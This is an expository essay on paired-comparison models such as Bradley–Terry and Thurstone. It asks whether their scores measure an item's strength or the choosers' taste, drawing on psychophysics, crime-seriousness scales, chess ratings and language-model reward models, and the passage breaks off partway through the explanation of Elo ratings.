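# Strength or taste: what paired-comparison scores measure in psychophysics, chess, consumer choice and reward models

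## What is a paired-comparison model, and what do its scores mean by themselves?

A paired-comparison model is a statistical model that turns many results of the form "A beat B" into one number for each item. In each trial, or paired comparison, one of two items wins or is chosen. An item's number is called its latent score because nobody observes it directly. The statistician picks the scores so that the differences between them predict how comparisons come out. Psychologists have used such models to scale sensations, chess federations to rate players, and economists and marketers to estimate what people want. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) adds journal citations, contests between chameleons, wine tasting and the marking of students' work.

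People usually compare items in pairs because they have no natural scale to measure them on, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends the method for such cases. In taste tests, people also judge more easily with only a few samples in front of them. If people give marks out of ten instead, Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, point out that one person's 3 may not be another person's 3, and that it is hard to decide how bad an image must be to earn a 1. Asking whether A is better than B avoids both problems, but the answer doesn't show whether either item is any good.

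AI developers use the same method to train language models. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. To train one, developers show annotators (people paid or asked to compare responses) two responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and adjust the network until the differences between its scores predict those choices as well as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a special case of the older method. A generated response has no identity that carries over between comparisons, as a chess player does between games, so its score has to come entirely from features of the text.

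### The logistic version and the normal version

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number. Write a and b for the numbers belonging to A and B. Then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

If A is three times as strong as B, A wins three-quarters of the time, to take the illustration in Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*. This is the ratio form. The odds that A beats B, meaning the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins, are simply a / b. Taking logarithms gives the log-odds form:

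log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s(A) − s(B),

where s(A) is the logarithm of a. These logged numbers are the latent scores, and they are what a reward model produces. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model at the end of the 1920s, in a paper on chess tournaments. Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the mathematician L. R. Ford did so again in 1957.

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had arrived at a near-twin in 1927. In the Thurstone model each item produces an internal value on each occasion, these values scatter around the item's average in a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the item with the higher value on that occasion wins. The simplest version supposes that all items scatter equally widely and independently, though Thurstone's full law allows for more. It gives

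P(A beats B) = Φ(m(A) − m(B)),

where m(A) and m(B) are the two averages and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve lying below x. The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two internal values. Put the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), in place of Φ and the result is Bradley–Terry.

### One table, read three ways

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. What should happen when A meets C?

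Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. The odds of A beating B are then 3 to 1, as are the odds of B beating C. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies these odds, so the odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, and A should win 90% of the time. The Thurstone model instead adds the distances between scores. On the standard normal curve, 75% of the area lies below 0.674, so A sits 0.674 above B and 1.349 above C. The area below 1.349 is 91.1%, so A should beat C 91.1% of the time.

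| | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 2.20 | 1.35 |
| Score of B | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Score of C (set to zero) | 0 | 0 |
| A beats B | 75% | 75% |
| B beats C | 75% | 75% |
| A beats C | 90.0% | 91.1% |

The two models' scores look different because their units differ, but their predictions are so close that for most purposes the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Even if the two 75% figures were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 meetings between A and C for the gap of 1.1 percentage points to reach two standard errors. Bower reports that on real data the models generally differ by less than a percentage point, so telling them apart would take thousands of observations on every pair. Tsukida and Gupta explain that because the logistic curve has fatter tails, Bradley–Terry puts evenly matched items slightly closer together and lopsided pairs slightly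 further apart.

A, B and C could be weights in a laboratory, where a volunteer lifts two at a time and reports which is heavier. They could also be chess players at a club (ignoring draws), or coffees in a café, where customers taste two and name the one they like better. If all three settings yield the percentages above, A scores 2.20 and B scores 1.10 in each, and the forecast for A against C is 90%, because the calculation doesn't depend on what "beats" means.

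How we should view the 25% of comparisons that B wins against A depends on what is being compared. A volunteer who calls B heavier has made a mistake that a balance would reveal. When B beats A at chess, the result stands, but most people would call it an upset and still think A is the better player. A customer who prefers coffee B hasn't got anything wrong.

So the same score can be read in two ways. On the *strength reading*, it estimates a property of the item, and a comparison that goes the other way is noise or error. On the *taste reading*, it summarises what the choosers want, and disagreement between them is a real difference in preference rather than error. The subject matter doesn't always settle which reading fits. A professional taster checking coffee for defects is closer to the weight-lifter than to the café customer, and it isn't obvious which reading fits chess.

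The same percentage can come from different patterns of choice. If customers choose A over B 75% of the time, each customer may choose B one time in four, or a quarter of them may always choose B while the rest always choose A. A small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which Bradley reprints, shows how pooling can hide such disagreement. Two judges each compared roasts from pigs raised on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. Diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. In the pooled data, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, a spread that chance could easily produce. Almost all of the statistical effect came from the judges' disagreement. Diet 2 ranked first in the pooled data although it was neither judge's outright favourite.

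Records of who judged what can reveal a split like this one, but they don't show whether the second judge has a poor palate or the two judges just like different pork. Reward modelling usually leans towards the first reading, in which scores measure strength rather than taste. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth.

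### What the comparisons fix, and what they leave open

Only differences between scores enter the equations. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same, so the zero point is a convention. The table above puts C at zero, but it could have put B there instead. Tsukida and Gupta compare such scores to temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. In the ratio form, multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the predictions unchanged, so scores of 9, 3 and 1 make the same predictions as 900, 300 and 100. Bradley removes this ambiguity by making the scores sum to one.

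If A scores 9 and C scores 1, the odds are nine to one that A is chosen over C. This doesn't mean that coffee A is nine times as good as coffee C, or that weight A is nine times as heavy as weight C. A careful lifter might reach nine-to-one odds when two weights differ by only a few grams.

The noise in the comparisons sets the unit of the scores. In the Thurstone version, a gap of 0.674 between A and B means 0.674 standard deviations of scatter. If a tired volunteer whose internal values scatter twice as widely compares the same weights, the gap halves to 0.337 and A wins only 63% of the time. A score gap therefore depends on both how far apart the items are and how unreliable the comparisons are, and the comparisons alone cannot separate the two. With coffees, part of the "noise" may be variety among the customers, so a café with more varied customers could find smaller gaps between the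 same coffees.

Finally, a common scale needs a chain of comparisons connecting all the items. If the members of two chess clubs never play each other, the two clubs' ratings have unrelated zeros. Reward models have this problem at every prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, shows that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Suppose a poem scores 4 and an answer to a tax question scores 2. No annotator's choice implies that the poem is better. The network outputs both scores as if they were on one scale, but any relation between them comes from how the network generalises.

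### Why total wins are enough

Suppose each pair in the example meets 100 times and the results match the Bradley–Terry percentages exactly. A wins 165 comparisons (75 against B and 90 against C), B wins 100 and C wins 35. To fit the model, one needs only these three totals and the number of times each pair met. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it contains everything in the data that bears on the estimates.

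The reason is visible in the formula. The probability of the whole set of results is a product with one factor for each comparison. Whenever A wins, the factor has a on top, whoever the opponent was. Whenever A meets B, the factor has a + b underneath, whoever won. Multiply everything together and the result is

a^165 × b^100 × c^35 / [(a + b)^100 × (b + c)^100 × (a + c)^100].

The outcomes appear only in the exponents in the numerator, which are the items' total wins. The best-fitting scores make this product as large as possible, and at that point each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In a balanced design, where every pair meets equally often, all items face the same field, so the same rising curve links each item's score to its expected wins. An item with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

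This can produce scores that some people find unfair. Hamilton and colleagues describe a tournament of five teams in which D's only win is over E, and E's only win is over A, one of the two top teams. Bradley–Terry gives D and E the same score. E gets no more credit for beating a strong team than D gets for beating a weak one, because E has also lost to weaker teams, and in a balanced schedule the two effects cancel. An item can also rank below one that it beat head to head. In a test of eight coffees that Bradley reports, with 26 judgments on each of the 28 pairs, one coffee won 92 comparisons and another won 102. The coffee with 92 wins ranks lower, although it beat the other 14 to 12.

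When the schedule is unbalanced, the totals remain sufficient but no longer give the ranking directly. Bradley's other example is a taste test of four versions of a product. Version 1 collected 66 preferences, against 56 for version 3 and 45 for version 4, but had the lowest score of the four. It had been in more than twice as many comparisons as version 3 or version 4, and 140 of those were against version 2, the strongest.

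Halpern and colleagues give the corresponding theorem for reward models. If comparisons are unlimited and the network can give each response any score, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses to a prompt by their average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score. The theorem holds whether or not the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry equation, so the ranking can be read as a tally of wins even where the model is false.

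### Why a good fit does not favour either reading

And the model can be false. It requires odds to multiply along every chain, as they did in the worked example:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

This is the transitivity-of-odds condition, from which the statistician I. J. Good derived the model in 1955. A rock-paper-scissors pattern violates it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, all three win equally often in a balanced design, so the fit gives them equal scores and forecasts 50% for every pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the condition fails, the fitting procedure still returns scores, and these give the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

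Many data sets do pass the test. In an experiment by P. T. Young that Bower reports, rats chose sugar over wheat 55% of the time and wheat over casein 70% of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that they would choose sugar over casein 74% of the time, and they did so 73.8% of the time. When students chose between colour schemes for cars, preferences of 71% and 73% in two pairs predicted 87% for the third, and the observed figure was 89%. Bradley's four-version taste test also fits, with discrepancies no larger than chance would produce.

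Even a fit this good does not show that the scores are real magnitudes, or that they are one definite kind of thing. The terms used for them encourage that reading but are not evidence for it. Bower wrote of "response strengths" in rats choosing food, Zermelo of "playing strengths" and Bradley of "worth". Fang and colleagues call the parameter "strength" in the ratio form and call its logarithm "utility". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, introduces reward models using a "latent strength" that preferences reflect noisily.

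The better reason for doubt is that many routes lead to the equation. Hamilton and colleagues collected them. In one from sport, two teams score at random moments, each at its own steady rate, and the first goal wins. The chance of winning then follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with the scoring rates as a and b. A sudden-death shoot-out gives the same form. Other routes come from psychology. In 1960, R. J. Audley used what is in effect the same race, with two possible responses in place of the teams and the earlier response as the choice. R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom also leads to the equation, as do Thurstone's internal values if they follow certain curves other than the normal. Bower derived it from watching rats in a T-shaped maze. In his model, a rat looks left and right at random and has a fixed chance of approaching each side when looking at it, which gives the ratio rule.

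Still other derivations assume nothing about how players perform or choosers decide. One picks the probabilities that maximise entropy, meaning they add as few assumptions as possible, while giving each item as many expected wins as it actually had. Another starts from the requirement that total wins be a sufficient statistic. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves everyone's total unchanged, so the model must give both sets of results the same probability. This can hold for every such triple only if the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. A league that wants its table to depend only on total wins is therefore committed to the Bradley–Terry model, whatever it believes about talent.

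A test of fit can't show whether the scores measure strength or taste, because both readings use the same equation. If the model passes, one number per item summarises the comparisons well. Failure means that one number is too few, which could happen as easily with chess players who have awkward styles as with coffees that appeal to different people. Choosing between the readings takes information that isn't in the table of wins, such as the masses of the weights measured on a balance.

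Pukdee and colleagues describe a case where neither reading has much basis. A developer builds a dataset by drawing each "winning" response from one source, say a good model, and each "losing" response independently from another, say a bad model. The Bradley–Terry equation then holds exactly, even though nobody has compared the responses. A response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source was to produce it than the bad one.

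## Did Thurstone's psychophysics measure a real magnitude?

A balance can show when a volunteer has misjudged which of two lifted weights is heavier. It serves as an outside criterion, meaning something other than the judgments that settles which item should have won. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates sensations to physical stimuli, began with cases like this, and the strength reading suits them. Thurstone then applied its methods to handwriting and crimes, which have no such criterion. He instead offered a check on whether the judgments were consistent with one another.

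### Weber's weights and Fechner's sensations

The German physiologist Ernst Weber did the early experiments in the first half of the nineteenth century. Dzhafarov and Colonius describe them in *Fechnerian Idea* as systematic pairwise comparisons of weights and of line segments. Weber found that people's ability to tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio, not their absolute difference. Suppose a volunteer comparing 100 grams with 110 grams picks the heavier one 75% of the time. By Weber's law, the same volunteer will also be right 75% of the time with 200 and 220 grams, or with any other pair in which one weight is 10% heavier.

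In *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), Thurstone took care to state Weber's law without mentioning sensations. Within one sense and under constant conditions, all pairs of stimuli that people tell apart correctly in the same proportion of trials have the same ratio. An experimenter can observe everything in that statement, because it involves only the size of the stimuli, such as weights in grams, and the percentage of correct answers.

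Sensation came in with Gustav Fechner, a German physicist. In Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), equal relative increases in a stimulus produce equal increases in sensation. If the stimulus R rises by a small amount dR, the sensation S rises by

dS = K × dR / R,

where K is a constant. Adding up these small steps, starting from R₀, the weakest stimulus a person can feel, gives Fechner's law:

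S = K log (R / R₀).

Logarithms behave in the required way. Going from 10 to 11 raises the logarithm by 0.0414, and so does going from 100 to 110. Fechner concluded that the formula lets us calculate the amount of a sensation from the size of the stimulus, and so measure it.

Psychophysicists measured sensation in just noticeable differences, supposedly the smallest differences a person can detect. Thurstone, in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), objected that nobody had ever found one. As the difference between two weights grows, the chance of telling them apart rises smoothly, with no point at which the difference suddenly becomes perceptible. Experimenters therefore pick a percentage, usually 75%, and call a difference "noticeable" when people judge it correctly that often.

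It can also be unclear which physical quantity people are judging. Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), gives the example of volunteers judging which of two circles is larger, who might go by diameter or by area. He argued that Fechner's law could not hold for both. That is a slip, because the logarithm of the area is twice the logarithm of the diameter plus a constant, so if the law holds for one it holds for the other. But his worry is reasonable for quantities that are not related in this way. Someone has to decide what to measure before a physical measurement can serve as a criterion.

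### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone came to the problem through teaching at the University of Chicago. In his later introduction to these papers, in *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled that it was more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious than which of two weights was heavier. The answers gave him a table of percentages, one for each pair of offences, and he spent months looking for a theory that would fit all of them.

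The theory appeared in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). When someone looks at a specimen of handwriting, some process in them registers how good it is. Thurstone called this the discriminal process, and left open whether it was mental, neural, chemical or electrical. The same specimen can produce different processes on different occasions. The process it produces most often determines its scale value, S, and the standard deviation of the scatter around that value is its discriminal dispersion, σ. A specimen that is hard to judge, as a page of German script might be for American readers, has a large dispersion.

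In a paired comparison each specimen produces its own process, and the person chooses whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The difference between the two processes varies from trial to trial. If both scatter normally (and jointly so), the difference is normal too, with average S₁ − S₂ and standard deviation

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here r is the correlation between the two specimens' deviations on the same trial. Specimen 1 wins whenever the difference comes out positive, so its percentage of wins shows how many standard deviations the average difference lies above zero. Call that number x₁₂. It is 0 when specimen 1 wins half the time, 0.674 when it wins 75% of the time and 1.282 when it wins 90% of the time. The full law follows:

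S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

The correlation r can be positive or negative. A judge in a generous mood may see both specimens as better than usual, which makes r positive. Or a very fine specimen may make the one next to it look worse, which makes r negative. The win rate alone therefore doesn't determine the distance between the specimens, which also depends on r. If both dispersions equal 1 and specimen 1 wins 75% of the time, the distance is 0.95 when r is zero, 0.67 when r is 0.5 and 1.17 when r is −0.5.

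If every pair could have its own correlation, each new percentage would add a new unknown and nobody could solve the equations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, which make progressively more assumptions.

| Case | What it assumes | Distance S₁ − S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges each pair many times; r is the same for all pairs | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) |
| II | Many observers judge each pair once; the values they perceive in each item are normally distributed across the group | the same |
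| III | In addition, r is zero | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | In addition, the dispersions differ only slightly | approximately 0.707 x₁₂ (σ₁ + σ₂) |
| V | In addition, all the dispersions are equal, and their common value is the unit | 1.414 x₁₂ |

In Case I the smallest workable set has five items. These give ten percentages, enough to solve for nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and the correlation. (The fifth item supplies the zero point and the unit.)

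Calculating a distance under Case V takes only a table of the normal curve and one multiplication. If specimen 1 wins 75% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.674, and the distance is 0.674 × 1.414, or about 0.95. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the same 75% gave a gap of 0.674, because the unit was the standard deviation of the difference between two internal values. Thurstone's unit is the standard deviation of a single item's internal value, which is smaller, so the distance is a larger number but the predictions are the same.

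Thurstone warned against using Case V without testing whether the dispersions are equal, and *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) shows how unequal dispersions can distort the scale. Suppose three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, have dispersions of 2, 3 and 4.5, with B two units above A and C three units above B. B then beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B 71% of the time. Under Case V, the two distances would come out equal, although the second is 1.5 times the first. Counting in just noticeable differences leads to the same mistake. Thurstone thought equal dispersions were a safe assumption for lifted weights, because experimenters use cylinders that look alike and keep them at the same temperature, but he thought they were unlikely for English compositions.

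### A scale without grams

Thurstone compared the three laws by asking which variables each one relates.

| | Physical size of the stimulus | Position on the psychological scale | How often people confuse two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's law | yes | no | yes |
| Fechner's law | yes | yes | no |
| Thurstone's law | no | yes | yes |

Because the law does not use physical size, it applies to handwriting as easily as to weights, but it also provides nothing to check a judgment against. Thurstone accepted this, writing that the percentages in the law are "merely proportions of similar judgments", not proportions of correct ones. If 75% of judges prefer one specimen of handwriting, the law does not imply that the other 25% are mistaken.

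Thurstone still spoke of correct and incorrect judgments in *Psychophysical Analysis*, where the stimuli had a known order. Someone who has used a balance to find out which of two weights is heavier can mark the wrong judgments, but knowing which is heavier doesn't change the scale values.

Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and added that if it had any physical reality, nobody had the remotest idea what that might be like. When one person does all the judging, even the normal curve is part of the definition. The psychologist in effect stretches or squeezes each part of the scale until the processes produced by a given specimen form a normal curve along it. The same stretching isn't guaranteed to work for every other specimen.

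In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone says that a point on the scale isn't a quantity, and that no experience on it is twice as good or twice as strong as another. He doesn't think it matters whether the experiences are really spaced along a line, provided they behave as though they were.

*The Measurement of Attitude* (Thurstone and Chave, 1929) gives a reason not to conclude from all this that the scale is a fiction. It compares attitudes to volume, which is also an abstraction. We can find the volume of a glass paperweight by measuring its dimensions or by seeing how much water it displaces, and the two answers may differ slightly. Nobody observes the volume itself, only these indications of it, and we trust them because they roughly agree.

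The comparison is fair, but a ruler and a tank of water are different instruments and could have given very different results. A table of paired comparisons comes from one instrument used many times, so agreement within the table is weaker evidence that there is something outside it to measure.

### The test that replaced the balance

Harold Gulliksen described Thurstone's test in *A Tribute to L. L. Thurstone* (Gulliksen, 1956). For any three items, the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third should roughly equal the distance from the first to the third, with each distance calculated from a separate set of judgments.

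In the earlier example with A, B and C, the two 75% results put A 1.91 above C in Case V's units. If A then beats C only 80% of the time, instead of the predicted 91%, the distance calculated directly from that result is 1.19, and the scale has failed. Nineteen items yield 171 percentages, but in Case V the psychologist has only 18 scale values to adjust, since one item is set at zero, so the data can contradict the scale in many ways. Thurstone described the same idea as erasing some of the percentages from the table and using the theory to reconstruct them.

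A graphical version checks the assumptions separately. It takes two items, a and b, converts every other item k's percentages of wins over a and over b into x-values, and plots one against the other. According to Thurstone, a straight line supports the normal curve, and a slope of one supports equal dispersions.

A table of judgments need not pass this test. If it does, one position per item, with a dispersion for each if necessary, reproduces all the judgments. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, held that nothing counts as measurement unless the distances between items add up, and that when they do, the items lie along a single dimension.

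Thurstone wrote that consistency on the test could be found for only one form of distribution, and he suggested comparing the normal curve with triangular and other curves. He reported that a rectangular distribution produces gross discrepancies. But the logistic curve behind the Bradley–Terry model makes almost the same predictions as the normal curve, so in practice a table can be consistent on two scales with slightly different spacing.

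A bigger limitation is that judges can be consistent and wrong. If black paint made cylinders feel heavier to everybody by the same amount, each black cylinder would move up the scale by that amount. The distances would still add up, because the error would be part of the cylinder's scale value. Weighing the cylinders on a balance would reveal the error. But if readers of handwriting all overrate blue ink in the same way, the consistency test won't reveal it, and there is no equivalent of a balance to check their judgments against.

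### One judge many times, or many judges once

In Case I, one person judges the same pair many times. The scatter in the judgments is then variation within that person, and it can reasonably be treated as noise around a typical response. But few people will compare the same two crimes several hundred times, and if they did, they would remember their answers. Case II instead uses many people, each of whom judges every pair once.

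Thurstone used the same equation for one observer and for a group. For one observer, the curve is normal by definition, because the scale is chosen to make it so. For a group, he had to assume that the degrees of excellence different people see in a specimen also form a normal curve. He thought this safe provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of the specimen.

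An example shows why the warning matters. Suppose four plain specimens of handwriting sit at −2, −1, 0 and 1 on the scale, each with a dispersion of 1. A fifth specimen is full of flourishes, which half the judges love and half hate. The first group places it around +2 and the second around −2, with a dispersion of 1 within each group. It beats the plain specimen at 0 half the time, so the scale puts it at 0 too, although neither group places it around there.

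Case V would reveal this, because with the flourished specimen at 0 it predicts 76% wins against the plain specimen at −1, and the true figure is 61%. Case III might miss it, because it lets the flourished specimen have its own dispersion, and a value of about 3.4 reproduces the 61%. Against the specimen at −2, it then predicts 71% when the true figure is 75%, a gap that could be mistaken for chance in a group of a few hundred. The fitted dispersion would suggest that the specimen was very ambiguous, when in fact hardly any judge was unsure about it.

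Thurstone later accepted that values across a group are often not normally distributed. He wrote that one can hardly assume a normal curve of liking across people for foods such as oysters and artichokes. His remedy was to build the scale from each person's repeated judgments, and only then to check whether the group's values were normal, skewed or two-peaked.

### Which handwriting is better?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike had already built a scale of handwriting quality, using a procedure that Thurstone identified as Case V without the theory. Kate Hevner tested Thurstone's method on handwriting, under his supervision, in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930).

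Hevner had 320 people, from schoolchildren to handwriting experts, write the phrase "A very good explanation" on a card. Ten adults sorted the cards into seven piles from best to worst. Hevner drew a graded series from these, ending up with 20 specimens, or 190 pairs to compare. The 370 judges whose work she used were students at four American colleges and universities. They judged the pairs in their own time, without supervision. Handwriting suited this better than lines or weights, which the students could have measured.

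The instructions limited the role of personal taste by defining quality as neatness, uniform slant, and uniform stems and ovals, and by telling the judges to ignore the "character" of the writing and any personal associations. Hevner then applied Case V, leaving out percentages of 97 or above and 3 or below as too unreliable. The 20 specimens covered 7.69 units. Predicted and observed percentages differed by 2.4 points on average, and chance alone would shift an even split among 370 judges by about two points. This is a good fit, although pairs from opposite ends of such a long scale contribute little to the test, because any reasonable model would predict near-unanimity for them.

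Hevner also had the same people judge the specimens in two other ways, which comes closer to measuring one property by independent methods. They ranked the 20 specimens from best to worst, and they sorted a larger set, including those 20, into 11 graded piles. The ranking gave nearly the same scale as the paired comparisons, and the two sets of values fell along a straight line when plotted against each other. But Hevner had converted each ranking into wins and losses and put them through the same equation, so the two methods were not fully independent.

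When the values from sorting into piles were plotted against those from either paired comparisons or rankings, they fell along a curve, so the methods disagreed about how far apart the specimens were. Hevner preferred paired comparisons and rankings, partly because they had passed the consistency test and nobody had devised such a test for the piles. She also pointed out that sorting into a fixed number of piles squeezes together the specimens at either end. These are reasons to distrust the piles, but they don't show that the other two methods gave the true spacing. If the specimens had been weights, one could at least have plotted both scales against grams.

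The strength reading still has some support here. The instructions named features of the writing itself, and someone with a ruler and a protractor could have measured the slant of every letter. A judge who preferred a page because its slants varied wildly would have been making a mistake, but only because of how the instructions defined quality. A different definition would have made different judgments mistaken, and the equation would have worked the same way.

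### Which crime is worse?

Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to compare the seriousness of offences without defining "serious". The students went through all 171 pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and underlined the more serious one in each pair, guessing if they had to. Some students in a preliminary trial hadn't known all the terms, so everyone received a sheet defining the offences.

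Thurstone said explicitly that he was measuring seriousness "as judged". The students could be wrong by an objective standard, such as the consequences of each crime, without affecting the study. He also called the use of 266 different judges a weak point in the argument, because he had to assume that opinions about each offence clustered around a group average. He thought this assumption tolerable mainly because the final scale fitted well.

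The fit was good. Thurstone set vagrancy, the least serious offence, at zero. Seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562. Using these scores and the dispersions he estimated for the two offences, the model predicted that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Other predictions missed by six or seven percentage points, and a few by eight or nine. A percentage based on 266 people has a standard error of up to about three points, so misses of that size are large but not very surprising among 171 pairs.

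All four sex offences ranked above every property offence. Rape ranked as the most serious, just above homicide, although 56% of the students had called homicide worse when comparing the two directly. Homicide ranked lower because it had done less well in comparisons with the other offences. Thurstone suggested that the reversal might be due to unreliability in the data, which is possible, since 56% is about two standard errors from an even split.

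Thurstone reduced 171 opinions about crime to a short list of numbers that predicted them fairly well. This achieved his aim of showing that judgments full of "personal opinion, bias, and even strong feeling" could be treated quantitatively. The result doesn't show whether the crimes had a seriousness of their own that the students were trying to detect.

### When the judges change

If a scale value belongs to the item, it should stay the same when only the judges change. Thurstone's own experiments with films show that it may not. His 1952 lecture *The Measurement of Value* describes high-school students who compared pairs of offences a day or two before watching a film about the life of a gambler, and again a few days afterwards. They judged gambling to be a much more serious offence after the film, although gambling itself had not changed.

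A defender of the strength reading could reply that the film had taught the students something. Perhaps they had underestimated the harm gambling does, and the second score was closer to the truth. But the film may have been propaganda, in which case the first score was closer. Both sets of judgments can be perfectly consistent, so the scale can't show which score is more accurate without separate evidence of how much harm gambling does.

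Results were similar after a longer gap. About seventy years after the original study, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave 260 college students the same 171 pairs and definitions. Stone was struck by how similar the two scales were, but their correlation was only 0.51, so one set of values accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The one clear outlier was bootlegging, which students had rated as more serious in the 1920s, during Prohibition. They had also rated seduction as more serious then.

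In his 1929 essay, Thurstone avoided having to choose between the item and the judges by describing the value of an object and people's attitude towards it as "the two faces of the same thing". The same number can be read as the seriousness of gambling or as the students' attitude to it, depending on the purpose of the measurement. This view doesn't fit neatly with either the strength reading or the taste reading, though it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a student who disagrees with the majority has made an error.

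Lifted weights remain the best case for the strength reading, but even there the reading needs qualifying. Suppose a volunteer compares weights of 100, 110 and 121 grams and gets each neighbouring pair right 75% of the time. Case V spaces their scores evenly, 0.95 apart, although the gaps in mass are 10 and 11 grams. The scores put the weights in the right order, but the distances between them reflect how easily this volunteer can tell the weights apart. Practice would increase those distances without changing the masses. We know that the order is right, and that the volunteer's other answers were errors, only because someone has weighed the weights on a balance.

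## What does a chess rating measure?

Chess ratings fall between Thurstone's two kinds of material, weights and crimes. They rest on firmer data than scores for the seriousness of crimes, because the result of a chess game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But scores for weights can be checked against mass, which a weight has whether or not anyone compares it with another, and nobody has found an equivalent property of chess players against which to check their ratings.

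### Zermelo's incomplete tournament

If every player in a tournament meets every other player equally often, adding up the points is enough to rank them. Zermelo wanted a method for tournaments in which some games never take place. The statistician Mark Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo gave each player an unknown positive strength and used the ratio formula that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered. He then looked for the strengths that would make the tournament's actual results most probable. This method, called maximum likelihood estimation, was still new in 1928.

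Suppose four players play only three matches, of four games each. Anna beats Boris 3–1, Boris beats Clara 3–1, and Dmitri also beats Clara 3–1. Anna and Dmitri each score three points out of four, while Boris has the most points because he played twice as many games. Zermelo's method gives Anna a strength of 9, Boris 3, Clara 1 and Dmitri 3. Anna rates above Dmitri because her opponent was stronger, and the method gives her a 75% chance of beating him although they have never played each other.

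With more games, nobody can work out the strengths directly from the results this way, so Zermelo devised a procedure that approaches them in steps. It starts with a guess at each player's strength and uses the guesses to calculate how many points each player should have scored. It then multiplies each strength by the player's actual points divided by the expected points, and repeats the calculation until the expected points match the actual ones.

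The procedure needs results that connect the players in both directions. If Anna had won all four games against Boris, no finite strength would be high enough for her, because a higher one would always make her results more probable. Zermelo dealt with this by splitting a tournament into groups within which the strengths can be estimated. If one group won all its games against another, he could rank the first above the second but couldn't say by how much. If two groups played no games against each other, even their order can remain unknown.

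Zermelo's model does not allow for draws. He suggested counting each win as two wins and each draw as one win and one loss, which amounts to giving half a point for a draw. Glickman points out that this doubles the apparent number of games, making the estimates look more precise than they are. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a short note on the history of measurement, credits Zermelo with noticing that the method could be used when some games were unplayed and could link separate tournaments.

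Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Everyone there had played everyone else twice, so the method ranked the players in the same order as the score table and added only an estimate of how far apart they were in strength. Chess federations did not use the idea for another thirty years.

### How Elo's system works

Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Milwaukee and a strong chess player, took over the US Chess Federation's rating committee in 1959. The federation adopted his system in 1960, and FIDE, the international federation, followed in 1970. According to Glickman, Elo's system rests on Zermelo's model, but Elo may not have known about the 1928 paper, since he didn't cite it.

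Elo needed a rating that clerks could update for thousands of players whose abilities were changing. Much like Thurstone, he assumed that a player's performances vary from day to day and form a normal curve around the player's average. He set the standard deviation at 200 points for everyone and kept the 200-point classes, such as Expert and Class A, that American players already used.

The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. If one player's average is 200 points higher, the gap is 0.707 standard deviations, so the normal curve gives that player a 76% chance of performing better. This model is Thurstone's Case V with 200 points as the unit.

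By the mid-1980s, both federations' computer programs were using the logistic curve instead. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's expected score is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

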